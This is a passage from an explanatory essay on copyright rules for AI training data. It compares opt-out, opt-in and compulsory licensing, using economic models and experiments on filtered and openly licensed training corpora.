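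Paying large numbers of people can be cheap if software automates it. Peukert gives the example of YouTube's Content ID, which recognises copyrighted material in uploaded videos and lets the owner block the video or earn money from it. By 2021 it had processed hundreds of millions of claims, and owners chose the money in more than 90% of them. But Content ID works by finding copies, and a chatbot's answer usually doesn't contain any, so a licensing body would need some other way to divide the money, such as counting the works in the training data. If a work's share came to 72 cents, the body could easily spend more on finding the owner than it paid out.

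### What would it do to the economy?

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) cites an estimate that paying everyone who wrote a model's training text would cost billions of dollars, even at low wages. The estimate is a useful measure of the work that went into the text, but a poor guide to licence fees. A newspaper that sells an old article for training has already paid the journalist, so it may accept much less than the article cost to write.

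Biga's brief makes the most detailed recent case for the opt-out rule. The Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, published it in September 2026, and Meta funded the research. In its central scenario, an opt-out rule preserves €942 billion in additional EU output by 2035 compared with an opt-in rule. An exception without an opt-out would deliver €1.2 trillion, so letting creators refuse would cost €258 billion.

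The €942 billion and the €258 billion add up to the whole €1.2 trillion, so either Biga measures all the gains against an opt-in baseline, or he assumes that an opt-in rule would eliminate them. Either way, the result depends on how much an opt-in rule would slow AI down, and the experiments with permitted data give less reason to expect a drastic slowdown. Some of his other arguments don't depend on the estimate, such as that companies have already invested on the basis of the present law and can move to countries with looser rules. He also argues that charging fees before AI products are mature and profitable could leave creators with no industry to collect from. That is a reason to postpone payment, but it is incomplete without some account of when payment would begin.

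Peukert reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In his model, AI loses value unless people keep producing new work for it to learn from, and an opt-out rule without payment gives them no reason to. He cites four studies of stock photo platforms in which the supply of new images fell by around 20% after a platform opened its pictures to AI training or accepted AI-generated ones. Estimates of what asking first would cost usually leave out this loss from not asking.

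With one set of assumptions, Peukert's model gives these annual benefits to society as a whole:

| Rule | Total benefit |
|---|---|
| Compulsory licence with the best fee | $98.8 billion |
| Opt-in, with equal bargaining power | $84.6 billion |
| Exception without an opt-out | $79.8 billion |
| Exception with an opt-out | $73.9 billion |

The opt-out rule comes last because some creators withdraw their work and nobody gets paid to make more. Peukert stresses that these numbers only illustrate how the model behaves and aren't policy advice. The ranking would change if AI depended less on new work, or if creators kept producing it without payment, as the plumber with his advice page probably would.

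The compulsory licence comes out best in this model mainly because it benefits the people who use AI. Creators receive about $2.2 billion, but producing the extra work costs them nearly as much, which leaves them with $3 million between them. Under the opt-in rule they would keep $32.2 billion. On these assumptions, the licence is best for society as a whole but gives creators almost none of the gain, and someone who thinks creators are owed a share for past work will want a higher fee than Peukert's.

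### What do models lose without the refusers?

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested how websites' refusals affect the performance of small language models. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, and removed the pages of sites that barred AI crawlers in January 2025, even if Common Crawl had copied those pages before the ban. This removed 8% of the text. They then trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one on the full collection and one on the filtered collection, using 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text) for each model.

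On ten standard tests, the filtered model averaged 42.8 and the unfiltered one 42.5. This lead comes from a single test, Winogrande, on which the filtered model scored 57.5 and the unfiltered one 52.2, where guessing would give 50. Without Winogrande, the unfiltered model leads by about 0.3, so the result is best read as a tie. Both models were also weak. On a common-sense test with five answer choices per question, both got about 20% right, no better than guessing, so that test couldn't have revealed a difference.

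The filtered model did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false statements written to mislead. Fan and colleagues also took a model trained on filtered text and, in the last stage of training, added back text from the sites that had refused. Adding medical sites noticeably improved the model's knowledge of medicine.

Removing news sites made little difference. Excluding 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had refused, took out another 4% of the text and left the average at 42.6. Fan and colleagues think this is partly because other sites republish the news. In the full collection, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 words with a page from The New York Times' website, and after filtering 0.267% still did. The filter had removed the newspaper's own pages but left many copies of its articles on other sites, just as a refusal on the illustrator's site doesn't remove the fox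 from the fan page. The loss from honouring refusals is small in this experiment partly because the filter leaves copies of the refused work in the data.

*Apertus* (2025) describes a much larger project that applied refusals to older copies in the same way. Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens in more than a thousand languages. They removed pages from sites that had since barred AI crawlers. A novelist who refused in 2024 could therefore keep a 2019 post out of Apertus, but not out of models that companies had already trained. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the successor, released in October 2026, can also process images and sound, and that it beats its predecessor on nearly every test while keeping the rule about refusals.

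Apertus is still an opt-out project, because it uses pages whose owners said nothing. An opt-in rule would also remove those pages, which make up most of the web.

### Training only on text with permission

Kandpal and colleagues tested something close to an opt-in rule. Their dataset, the Common Pile, is eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, code, government documents and old books. All of it is meant to be in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose.

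Even finding openly licensed work took some investigation, because people often repost others' work under licences they had no right to grant. Kandpal and colleagues rejected an existing collection of YouTube transcripts for this reason and chose more than 2,000 channels by hand. For ordinary web pages, they searched 52 of Common Crawl's collections for signs of an open licence, then manually checked the thousand largest sites. They admit that some mislabelled work probably remains.

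They trained two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. Both performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with a similar amount of computation. Later researchers trained a smaller model, TinyComma, on the same collection. According to *Anchored Decoding* (2026), it was the best openly licensed model of its size but performed worse than models trained on legally riskier text.

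An open licence comes close to consent to AI training. A scientist who chose one in 2012 probably wasn't thinking of chatbots, but she did permit uses "now known or hereafter devised", in the words of a common licence. That is much more than leaving a robots.txt file blank. People disagree about how far the permission goes. The Common Pile includes works whose licence requires adaptations to carry the same terms, such as Wikipedia articles. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a Dutch collection of permitted text that excludes such works in case a trained model counts as an adaptation.

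Comma matched models that Meta released in 2023, and the leading models of late 2026 are far ahead of those. Xu and colleagues write that fully open models like Apertus also trail models whose makers publish the parameters but not the data. Much of the gap comes from scale, not permission. GPT-4, released in 2023, reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters, more than 250 times as many as Comma, and was trained on about 25,000 chips for nearly 100 days. When Kandpal and colleagues compared models of the same size and training budget, using licensed text reduced performance only a little.

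But a developer working on a larger scale would run short of permitted material. At about four characters a token, the Common Pile holds roughly two trillion tokens, while Apertus trained on 15 trillion. The shortage is worse for images. Peukert mentions a dataset of 12.4 million public domain images, compared with five billion in the largest collection from the open web. A developer could train on the permitted material more than once, buy more or ask for more, but couldn't simply replace the larger collection with the smaller one.

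Industry groups expect a much greater loss. Implement Consulting Group's *The TDM equation* estimates that €600 billion of Europe's gains from AI is at risk. It also reports a 50% drop in complex reasoning when developers have restricted access to copyrighted data, which it attributes to smaller and less varied datasets. Kandpal and colleagues kept the amount of training equal, which may explain why they found so little difference and why their result is weak evidence about a developer who needs ten times as much text. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade body for technology companies, presented the Implement study and argued that compulsory licensing would "price European innovators out of the market".

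### Who would lose under an opt-in rule?

A start-up that negotiates with 500 publishers needs about as many lawyers as Google would, but has far fewer customers to spread the cost over. EFF made this argument against AB 412, warning that the bill would entrench the large companies, and Brookings' *The problems with California's pending AI copyright legislation* (2025) also raised concerns about start-ups without the resources to comply. This objection is fair for licences that each company must negotiate itself. A free collection like the Common Pile has the opposite effect, because once somebody has checked the licences, a start-up can use the collection as easily as Google can.

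Researchers who pay for text may still not be allowed to share it. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose developers bought a licence for some of their German text. The licensed text made up 1.3% of the first phase of training, and most of the rest came from public web datasets. The developers could publish statistics about the licensed text but not the text itself, so nobody else can fully reproduce their work. An owner who sells access has good reason to forbid free copies, but science depends on other people being able to check the data.

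The evidence for smaller languages is mixed. Honouring refusals has so far removed less of Apertus's text in other languages than in English. But the Common Pile's openly licensed sources are mainly English, and a speaker of Slovak has much less openly licensed text to choose from. Biga warns that countries with restrictive rules will end up without models that understand their own culture. However, a small language has fewer publishers, so they are easier to find and ask, and the Dutch project shows that some developers will still try to build models with permission.

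Creators could lose as well. Peukert expects developers in an opt-in market to save money by dealing with a few large owners, so the illustrator would keep control over her fox but probably never receive an offer for it.

### Asking when somebody uses the model

In *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026), Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues at Sony AI propose asking for permission when a user requests something from a model, instead of seeking a single yes or no before training. Creators would enter their conditions in a registry and could change them later. Before the model produced anything, software would identify the artists and works named in the request and look up their conditions. Anyone missing from the registry would count as having refused.

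In their example, a user wants "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the singer Grimes. The registry has no entry for the song. Grimes allows people to use her voice with their own recordings but not with somebody else's song, so the software refuses and suggests a request she would accept.

This could make asking much less work, because the software consults only the few people a request names. It would suit a famous singer, and Sony owns one of the largest catalogues of recorded music. It would do less for the illustrator, since hardly anyone asks for a fox by her in particular. If a user asks for a fox in watercolour, the model may draw on her picture, but the software would have no name to look up. Hutiri and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't get consent for a whole genre and may favour artists who are already well known. They also leave open who would run the registry and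 what happens when several owners of one song disagree. Developers would still need a separate rule for the training itself.

### What a high cost excuses

If asking every owner is too expensive, Calabresi and Melamed's argument supports replacing the veto with a payment. It doesn't support removing the veto and paying nothing, as the opt-out rule does when a creator says nothing. A developer needs another reason for that. It could argue that training takes nothing creators are entitled to, or that distributing the money would use most of it up. The second argument is plausible against paying 72 cents to one illustrator, but weak against a fund that pays for new illustration.

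Since 2014 Britain has had a scheme for orphan works, which lets people use a work legally when they can't find its owner to ask. A museum that wants to print a photograph by an unknown photographer must first search for the owner. If the search fails, it can buy a licence from the government's Intellectual Property Office, which keeps the fee for at least eight years in case the owner appears. The museum can then use the photograph without anyone claiming that the photographer agreed. Searching this way for the owners of five billion pictures would be far too slow.
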